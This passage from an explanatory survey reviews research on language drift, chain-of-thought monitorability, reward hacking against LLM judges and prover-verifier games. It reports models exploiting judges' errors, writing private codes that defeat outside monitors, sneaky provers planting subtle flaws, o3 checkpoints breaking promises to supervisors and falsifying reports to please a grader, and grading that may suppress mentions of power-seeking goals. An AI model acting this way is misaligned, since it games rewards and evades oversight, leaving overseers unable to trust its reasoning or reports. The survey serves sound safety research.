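People understood three of the four speakers better than before, though one of those gains was a single point. The fixed listener also became a less accurate measure of how well people understood the speakers. When it was used only for testing, its success rate was within two points of people's for three of the speakers. Once it supplied the reward, it overstated people's understanding by 12 points for the speaker with continued caption training and by 7 for the one that used direct scoring. Like the Hanabi agents that Cui and colleagues trained with frozen partners, these speakers had partly adapted to one fixed listener.

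Two machines can share an interpretation of language that people don't, even if they were never trained together. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) paired off-the-shelf captioning and image-search systems. The search system had to use a caption to find the right picture among ten nearly identical video frames. It succeeded 27.9% of the time with machine-written captions and 17.4% with human ones, where chance is 10%. This is surprising because the people writing captions had seen all ten frames and tried to pick out what was distinctive, while the captioning system had seen only one.

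The researchers then gave people 1,044 of these sets, chosen so that the search system had solved exactly half of them from the machine captions. People solved 12.8% from the same captions, barely better than chance, and 54.3% from the human ones. The machine captions were in plain English, but most looked too vague to help anyone. Dessì and colleagues could not explain how the search system used them. They noted that both systems relied on the same image encoder, CLIP. A second overseer that shares components with the first may therefore agree with it for reasons no person could find in the text.

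Fitting text to a machine reader can also help people. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) describes a captioning model trained to help an existing search system find the right picture. On one collection of web images, people identified pictures better with the new captions than with the original descriptions. Those descriptions were noisy text scraped from web pages, so there was plenty of room for plain description to improve on them for both kinds of reader.

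### What held meaning in place

The speakers that began with English differed mainly in how far the reward could reach into their language. The commonest restraint is a penalty for moving away from the original model, which serves as a frozen reference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, still used when training language models on human preferences:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \Big]$$

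Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In practice, the algorithm often compares the two models' log probabilities for each token. If the policy gives a token a probability of one half and the reference gives it one in a thousand, the penalty for writing that token is about $6.2\beta$.

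In the image game, this penalty largely repaired the grammar, raising the average log probability of a message from −442 to about −12. But people's success rose only from 0.62 to 0.69, short of the 0.78 they had reached with the original captioning model before any reward training. The penalty depends on how probable the words are, so it doesn't change when "Mike has a hat" takes on a private meaning.

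Lee and colleagues saw the same limit in their translation relay when they rewarded English to which a language model gave high probability. They imagine two agents using the fluent phrase "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. In their experiments, the fluency reward brought the English score back from 12.4 to 21.6 with a language model trained on Wikipedia text. The score rose to 23.7 when they added a frozen image-matching model, which rewarded English that fitted the picture behind the caption. They found no swaps like "punk" for "child" in the networks trained this way. The image matcher was in effect another reader, which could not learn the pair's code and compared the English with the picture itself.

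Another restraint is to keep training on human text while the model learns the task. In the image game this protected people's understanding poorly. They scored 0.71 when the captions had a low weight in training and 0.69 when their weight equalled the reward's. In the translation relay, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* that a low weight on human text gave good German but let the English decay. Higher weights stopped the decay, but the German scored 0.9 to 3.6 BLEU points lower than with the paper's own method.

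That method trains a copy of the model on the task, then has the original imitate the copy's output for a limited number of steps. The original learns regular patterns faster than irregular ones, so it misses many of the copy's new quirks. The German improved by 12.6 points and the English stayed about as good as at the start. When Lu and colleagues switched to ordinary training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English began to get worse at once in each case. The pressure to drift evidently lasts as long as the task reward does, and a model that has kept its English for a long time is just as prone to drift once the method stops.

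People did best with speakers whose language the reward could not change. In these, the frozen captioning model wrote 20 candidate sentences and a small trained component picked one, so the reward affected which sentence was chosen but not what its words meant. The better version estimated how likely a listener was to find the target from each sentence, and weighed that against the captioning model's estimate of how natural the sentence was. People scored 0.86 with this speaker, compared with 0.78 with the captioning model alone.

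A speaker that only chooses among existing sentences can still give them a private meaning, as the test with human captions showed. Choosing also limits the speaker to sentences the original model already writes. Lazaridou and colleagues expected poor results with a general language model whose samples might not suit the task at all. A reasoning model trained to solve problems that its starting version almost never solves would have the same difficulty.

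### Drift when nobody is listening

Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer. No listener scores the chain of thought, but its language can still drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a mild example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", instead of the plain English "Only owners can merge."

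They define drift as the average divergence between human language and the model:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathrm{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Sullivan and Koller prove that drift, measured over the reasoning and the answer together, has a limit when a model learns by imitating a fixed set of texts, because improving at imitation keeps it near those texts. Rewarding only the answer sets no limit, since the reasoning can change in any way as long as the answers stay right. This describes how much drift training permits and does not predict how much a real run will show.

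Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. They trained each model five times by imitating written solutions and five times by reinforcement learning. Three other models then read growing portions of each solution, without seeing the question, and guessed the answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, these readers followed the reinforcement-trained solutions less well than the imitation-trained ones. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, so Sullivan and Koller conclude that a model's language drifts as it discovers new behaviour.

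Sullivan and Koller also had the separate runs read each other's reasoning, a form of cross-play. Runs of Llama and Gemma trained by reinforcement learning understood one another less well than runs trained by imitation, even though all the runs of a model shared a starting point and a set of problems. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction, but muddled reasoning could explain part of the difference. In one of their examples, the model confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, and knowing the run's vocabulary would not help a reader make sense of that.

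Sullivan and Koller's most discouraging theorem is that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because under their definition a model could write ordinary reasoning and still have unlimited drift by never giving the wrong answers that people sometimes give. They accept that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that wrote typical human reasoning and then the right answer would no longer mean what its reasoning said. They have not yet tested the theorem in training, but they cite DeepSeek's experience with an early version of its R1 model, which mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning. A penalty for mixing the languages made the text more readable but lowered performance.

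According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), several recent recipes for reasoning models drop the KL penalty, which normally keeps a model close to its starting point, on the grounds that such models naturally move away from it. *Scaling Up RL* itself keeps the penalty but occasionally replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate and learning slows. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, in training on human preferences, such resets also worked better than weakening the penalty. However, resets make the penalty less effective at preserving readability, since each one makes any drift that has already happened part of the new standard.

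### Rewarding reasoning that is informative

Rewarding a model for reasoning that a monitor reads correctly encourages it to write for that particular monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead use a reward that doesn't involve a monitor, based on how much a chain of thought reveals about the output that follows. This is the mutual information $I(O;Z\mid X)$, or how much reading the chain of thought $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the output $O$ once the prompt $X$ is known.

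To estimate it, the model answers the same prompt several times, producing $n$ pairs of reasoning and output. The algorithm then asks how probable each output would have been after its own reasoning, and how probable on average after all the sampled reasoning. Write $p_{ik}$ for the probability of output $i$ after reasoning $k$. The reward for pair $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+\dots+p_{in})/n}$$

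where $L_i$ is the length of output $i$. Suppose there are four samples, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the logarithm is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally probable after all four, the logarithm would be zero, because the reasoning would have said nothing specific about it. The logarithm can never exceed log $n$, and the estimate is a lower bound on the true mutual information.

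A high average reward could hide a few chains of thought that reveal nothing. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the reward at the 75th percentile of the samples, so that making an already informative chain more informative adds no reward.

A serious weakness of mutual information as a measure of legibility is that it ignores what words mean. A model could announce a trick whenever it is about to write honest code, and describe honest work whenever it is about to cheat. Its reasoning would predict its output perfectly and score as well as a truthful model's. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, proved that some mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for reasoning to help a monitor. A monitor may have what the paper calls an information gap, where its expectations about what follows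 a piece of reasoning differ from what the model does next. A model reading its own reasoning has no such gap, so a private code can satisfy this reward and still defeat every outside reader.

### Making new private meanings costly

The remedy in *Monitorability Is Trainable* is a limit on how far the output that follows a given chain of thought may move from what the starting model would have produced after the same text. The researchers measure the distance with the chi-squared divergence. For a new distribution $P$ and the reference $Q$, it is

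$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{o}\frac{P(o)^2}{Q(o)} - 1$$

Suppose that after a plain description of an honest fix, the starting model writes a cheating program 1% of the time. During training, the model begins to use that description as a private signal for cheating, and cheats after it half the time. The divergence for that text is 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 − 1, or about 24. The main coding experiment allowed 0.4. Because the measure divides by $Q$, the starting model's probability, it grows especially large for outputs that the starting model would hardly ever produce after that text.

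This reverses the older KL penalty, which in the image game kept the words close to the original model's but left their meaning free to shift. Anwar and colleagues let the model write different reasoning but penalize it when the same reasoning leads to a new output. They considered limiting the overall mix of outputs instead, but rejected this because a model could keep the mix constant while swapping what individual chains of thought meant. Their own limit is soft and applies to the average, so a code used in one case out of a hundred would add only about 0.24 and could still stay within the limit.

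For the main test, they started from a coding model whose earlier training had left its reasoning almost useless to a monitor. It usually passed the tests it could see with code that failed the full set, and the monitor, which read only the reasoning, caught very few of these cases. Recall below is the share of such tricks that the monitor flagged, and false alarms are the share of all other programs that it flagged:

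| Model | Recall | False alarms | Tricks | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.4% | 2.9% | 86.3% | 11.2% |
| Information reward, no limit | 54.5% | 20.1% | 10.7% | 20.7% |
| Information reward with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% | 26.6% | 48.6% |

Without the limit, the monitor caught more than half of the remaining tricks but also flagged a fifth of the other programs. With it, the monitor caught fewer tricks, and false alarms stayed close to their starting level. The limit also more than doubled the share of correct programs. Without it, the model gave up most of its tricks but often wrote programs that were wrong. The results varied between runs, and with looser limits the monitor caught a larger share of the tricks but raised more false alarms.

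To check whether the limit prevented private meanings, the researchers took reasoning from the trained models and had the starting model write the code that followed. With the limit, the starting model solved 47.6% of the problems from this reasoning, and the trained models solved 48.2% from the same text. Without the limit, the figures were 25.9% and 22.4%, a difference well within the noise. So meanings stayed stable under the limit, at least as far as solving the problems goes, but the experiment gives no clear evidence that they would have shifted without it.

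The same test shows that most of the improvement came from the trained model cheating less, because it had moved towards reasoning that already led to correct code. Admitting to the same tricks played a smaller part, though the monitor did catch the remaining ones more easily.

The monitor in the coding test was an unmodified copy of the model from which the policy had been trained, so a good result there could have been due to the similarity between the two. Other experiments used monitors less closely related to the policy. In one, a Qwen monitor read the reasoning of a model based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to deny known product defects to customers. Training raised recall from 39.5% to 93.1% and cut false alarms from 9.4% to 0.8%. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors from OpenAI and the Qwen family, neither of which had supplied any reward, improved by 3 to 11 percentage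 points at predicting whether a different model's response would be safe.

These monitors were all language models, so the results do not show that people would follow the reasoning any better. People might also have more to read, since the average chain of thought on a set of ethical dilemmas grew from about 33 sentences to 61. Anwar and colleagues have not yet tested whether the gains persist after later training, including training that rewards a model for evading a monitor.

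## What happens when a language model is optimised against one judge

Anwar and colleagues kept the monitor out of the reward. On many open-ended tasks, however, developers cannot check quality automatically, so they use a judge's score as the reward. Researchers keep a second, usually stronger, judge out of the training to find out what training has fitted the policy to.

In the standard design, one judge scores the policy's outputs throughout training, and a second is reserved for evaluation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, uses training judges with 3 and 20 billion parameters and an evaluation judge with 120 billion. At intervals, the researchers save a copy of the policy and have it answer a fixed set of test prompts, which both judges score. If both scores rise, the policy's answers are improving by both judges' standards. If the training judge's score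 keeps rising while the evaluation judge's stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge's errors. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining reward without doing what the designers wanted.

The second judge is a held-out overseer, so the comparison resembles cross-play. But it measures approval, and a judge can approve of an answer without following the reasoning behind it. Most of these experiments also score finished answers rather than chains of thought, and the judges are nearly always language models.

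### Two judges, two curves

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as its reference judge. The reference scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate it. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Because the small judges had learned from the reference, any gap between a small judge's score and the reference's pointed to a flaw in the imitation rather than different grading standards.

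Some of the small judges gave a score without reasoning first. Most policies trained with these judges eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their own judge, but the reference's scores for the same policies had fallen by the end of training, whatever the size of the judge. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

Other judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. When Liu and colleagues had first trained these judges to reproduce the reference's own reasoning, the policies kept improving by the reference's standard too. The judges' agreement with the reference before policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect, gave little hint of this result:

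| Small judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference's verdict on the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Worse by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the reference's written criteria | 89.7 | Worse by the end |
| 8B, own reasoning | 86.0 | Worse by the end |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference | 85.9 | Much better |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference | 89.3 | Much better |

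The judges that the policies exploited included the one with the highest agreement. A likely reason is that the agreement test used answers from existing models, none of which had been trained to score well with that judge.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar divergence with stronger reference judges. Their judges checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as reference judges.

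Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria the policy had just begun to receive credit for all three references rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so a developer could not have used it to decide when to stop.

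The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They compared how the policy answers normally with how it answers when it can see the rubric. The two become more alike while the policy is learning to meet the rubric's criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they stopped converging or began to diverge midway through training, within 100 steps of when the references' scores peaked.

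GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made nearly the same mix of mistakes. A common one was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Many errors that seem specific to one judge may therefore be shared errors that a weaker judge makes more often. Researchers could study this more directly by giving a judge a known bias and checking whether the policy learns to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for this.

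A system can exploit a faulty score without training a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of computer code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable ratings, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the change. A search for high scores favours the errors that raise them, whereas random errors might cancel out over many trials.

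### When the second judge approves too

Liu and colleagues' best policies also scored well with judges other than the reference judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and tested it on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. In creative writing it scored 89.6%, between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. But when they read the outputs, they found that the policy had earned its high scores by exploiting weaknesses the judges shared.

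Success with a second or third judge therefore doesn't prove that the answers are good. The judges here were also related, because the training judge had learned from the reference's reasoning, and both the reference and GPT-4.1 came from OpenAI. A less closely related judge might have detected the problem, but even an unrelated judge can make the same mistake.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows this with school mathematics, where the right answers are known. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct answers, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. It had to answer without working through the problem in writing, which kept its accuracy low. During training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

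Zhou then gave the answers to judges not used in the training and found that the model's mistakes had become more convincing to them as well. A Llama judge accepted 48% of wrong answers before the training and 57% after it. The share rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen judge.

If $p$ is the share of answers a judge accepts and $a$ is the share that are correct, the judge can overstate accuracy by at most

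$$p-a \le 1-a$$

because it cannot accept more than all of the answers. In Zhou's main experiment, accuracy began at about 0.21, so the limit was 0.79, and the gap reached 0.74. When the model could reason in writing, its accuracy began at about 0.84 and the gap was only 0.09. The danger is therefore greatest on problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to check helped most. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer, but about 1% when it had to commit first. However, the judge has to be able to solve the problem itself, and essays are harder to compare than numbers.

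Judges that use the same rubric can also share its flaws, so adding a second judge would not reveal them. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three reference judges compare the original model with the medical policy trained under the stronger judge. When they used the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, so training did little to discourage errors or padding.

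Some gains persist under a new judge. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports improvements that held up when two judges from different model families rescored the answers without the training rubric. These judges could see a correct answer to each question, so they did not have to rely only on how plausible the text looked.

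### A capable judge or a large lead

Developers may often have to train a new model with an older, weaker one as its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) imitated this by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics with the smaller Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The policy started slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it. Its reward kept rising after its accuracy had peaked at about 73% and begun to fall, while the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers weakened the judge further, this happened sooner. Training a critic to argue against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer, although the critic needed a word limit to stop it from exploiting the judge too.

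Kenton and colleagues describe the problem as worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. But weakening a judge both lowers its ability and widens the policy's lead over it, so their experiment cannot show which of the two matters. Wang (2026) tried to separate them in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using 12 pairings of small policies and frozen judges, again on school mathematics. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as their policy.

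The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points in any pairing, and it fell sharply in several. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance rate climbed from 68% to nearly 100% while accuracy dropped from 33% to 9%. The accepted mistakes were mostly ordinary errors in fluent solutions. In one solution, the policy calculated that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy improved by about five points, so it could have learned more from a better reward. The smaller policy still showed no clear gain.

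To compare judges that started from different error rates, Wang calculated a fooled fraction:

$$h=\frac{F-F_0}{1-F_0}$$

Here $F_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and $F$ is the share it accepts now. If that share rises from 20% to 60%, $h$ is 0.5, because the share has risen halfway from 20% to 100%, the point at which the judge accepts every wrong answer.

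Wang's results suggest that a judge's size advantage over the policy is not what protects it from being fooled. A 3-billion-parameter judge about six times the size of its policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after about 26 steps, while a 7-billion-parameter judge about five times the size of its policy took about 90. Another planned comparison pointed in the same direction.

These results count against the idea that the judge's lead alone determines how quickly it is fooled, but they don't settle what does. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not statistically separate the effect of the judge's own ability from that of its lead. There was clearer evidence that judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions before training tended to end with lower fooled fractions. Size did not reliably predict the final fraction across model families, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters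 ended anywhere from 0.37 to 0.85. The one judge smaller than its policy solved problems about as well as the policy did, so Wang barely tested the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues.

Wang also tested a Llama judge on the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, while those that had fooled the stronger ones sometimes did. This suggests that a stronger judge has fewer errors unique to it, so the policy learns to exploit errors that other judges share. The evidence is thin, partly because some of the answers that seemed to fool the strongest judge were correct and the scoring software had misread them. If the pattern holds, a stronger training judge would reduce reward hacking but make the remaining cases harder for a second judge to catch.

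### Learning to please the grader

A policy can exploit a judge without any representation of the judge. It could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the current judge rewards and doing it. This strategy would still work after developers replaced the judge, unlike habits that suit only one judge's quirks.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) call this strategy reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intended. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader.

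They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and research papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party, then

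$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

A copy that follows the grader uses the style often in the first case and rarely in the second, which gives a large positive gap. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model may recognise this as a test.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. It reports that, averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The models' preferences between the other parties changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

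In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The pattern was similar in a test of whether models would falsify regulatory reports.

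As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that Redwood Research had separately trained to exploit its rewards. Its average grader gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. When the researchers trained models to please a particular party, the method usually identified that party, though it was less reliable for models trained to please users.

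The percentages do not show how often released models behave this way, because the o3 checkpoints were not finished products and the researchers had planted the beliefs. But the results do raise a problem for testing with a second overseer, since a reward-seeking model that can tell who is grading it and what that grader likes may satisfy the new overseer without becoming more honest or clearer. The model's reasoning does not always reveal this. On tests designed to bring out the behaviour, the two o3 checkpoints examined wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but acted to please it in 39% to 42%.

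### When graders saw the reasoning

Developers can try to protect the chain of thought by keeping it out of the reward. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought.

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders see the chain of thought during part of the training of several recent models. It discovered this by running a newly built automatic detection system on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's evidence that the accident did little harm. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in the relevant training.

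OpenAI checked whether seeing the reasoning changed the graders' scores and found no easily measurable effect. Its monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can predict certain behaviours from a model's reasoning, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded chains of thought and found no change in the properties it examined. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to grading than the accident had in any released model.

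Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. But the first check had limited precision, because it compared the effect of seeing the reasoning with the effect of small changes to a grader's prompt. If those changes alter 3% of verdicts, which the reviewer considered plausible, the check could miss an effect on 1% of them. Even a weak effect might matter in a very large training run, and OpenAI treats the size of its runs as commercially sensitive.

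Average scores can also miss rare events. The reviewer imagined a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that marks down only those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed concerning statements like these. If it had, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but developers would have lost early evidence about its goals.

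According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's similar accident with Claude Mythos Preview went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Preventing such accidents may not be enough to keep reasoning readable. In the OpenAI case, the reviewer thought two other influences could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading: rewards for a model's answers can also change how it reasons, and a new model trained on an older model's outputs can pick up the older model's habits.

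## Training strong models so that weaker ones can check them

In most of the experiments with judges, the judge stayed the same while the policy found its weak points. Kirchner and colleagues also trained their overseer, using wrong solutions that a model had written to deceive it. They then tested the results on people who were not involved in the training. Their experiment bears directly on whether training a model to be understood by one small overseer also helps other readers.

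### The prover-verifier game

A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a small model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is right. The same network acts as a helpful prover or a sneaky one, depending on its prompt. Both have to convince the verifier, the helpful prover with correct solutions and the sneaky prover with wrong ones. The sneaky prompt asks for an otherwise detailed and coherent solution with a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

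Write $c(x,z)=1$ if solution $z$ gives the right answer to problem $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. The helpful prover $h$ and the verifier are complete if, for every problem,

$$c(x,h(x)) = v(x,h(x)) = 1$$

The verifier is sound if, for every prover $s$ of the same class as $h$ and every problem,

$$c(x,s(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,s(x)) = 0$$

Kirchner and colleagues proved that the game leads to completeness and soundness under ideal conditions. Suppose the verifier must commit to a rule first, and the provers then find their best replies. If the rule accepted even one wrong solution, the sneaky prover would submit it, so a stricter rule would have served the verifier better. The proof assumes that the provers can produce any solution. Real networks can't, and training may not find the best replies, so in practice the researchers aimed for high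 rates of both.

In these definitions, correctness depends only on the final answer, so a solution with muddled steps and the right answer counts as correct. The verifier therefore learns to predict whether the answer is right, which is not quite the same as checking the argument.

### A reward that puts conviction first

In theory, any solution that fits the prover's role should earn more than any that doesn't. The reward that worked best in practice breaks this rule. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the algorithm subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each one's score to get $V'$. The reward is then

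$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, and the verifier scores how convincing they are at 3, 2, 0.5 and −1.5. The average is 1, so the values of $V'$ are 2, 1, −0.5 and −2.5. If the first solution is right, its reward is 2. If the second is wrong, its reward is −1. The third gets the same penalty even if it is right, because its verifier score is below average.

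Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gave the same low score to every solution that didn't fit its role. It worked worse, and they suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, which would let a verifier do well by recognising which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Under the theoretical reward, the two stayed easy to tell apart. Under the reward that puts conviction first, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last.

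### Rounds that start afresh

Each round begins by training the verifier, which compares correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct ones higher. In the first round, all these solutions come from the starting model. In later rounds, solutions from earlier provers replace some of them. The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover against it until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions are as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones. The verifier and prover train on separate halves of the problems.

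Before the next round, both models return to their original weights. Only the verifier's mix of training solutions changes, and it now includes the tricks that worked in the last round. In the image-guessing game, the speaker and listener trained together for a long time and could build a private code. Here, the reset erases any code in the prover's weights, and the next verifier can learn of it only through solutions with known answers. That probably leaves less room for a private code, though Kirchner and colleagues did not test this by keeping the weights between rounds.

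The sneaky prover needed more training steps to fool the verifier as the rounds went on. This might have been a side effect of learning two roles at once, because it shared its weights with the helpful prover. The researchers therefore trained separate attackers with no helpful role, and these also took longer to succeed against later verifiers. A verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round. One about a hundredth of the prover's size resisted every attack after the first round within the 8,000 steps allowed.

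### What people could check in 45 seconds

In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers excluded four whose answers were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors hadn't supplied any of the reward, so they served as held-out overseers.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) first describes, for comparison, a model trained for correctness alone. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. The contractors took longer to check them and made nearly twice as many errors as with less optimised solutions. The damage was greatest on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

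With the helpful prover, the contractors became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they could check its solutions about as well as the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems. The method therefore kept solutions readable as the model improved but did not make them clearer than they were at the start.

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts final accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues think their comparison may overstate the tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it.

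The small verifier and the contractors may have agreed partly because both models had already trained lightly on human-written mathematics, which exposed the verifier to the kind of solution people expect. School problems also have fairly standard solutions. The contractors saw only problems for which the researchers could find both a correct and an incorrect solution, which left out about a third of the problems in each round.

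### When the deception carries over too

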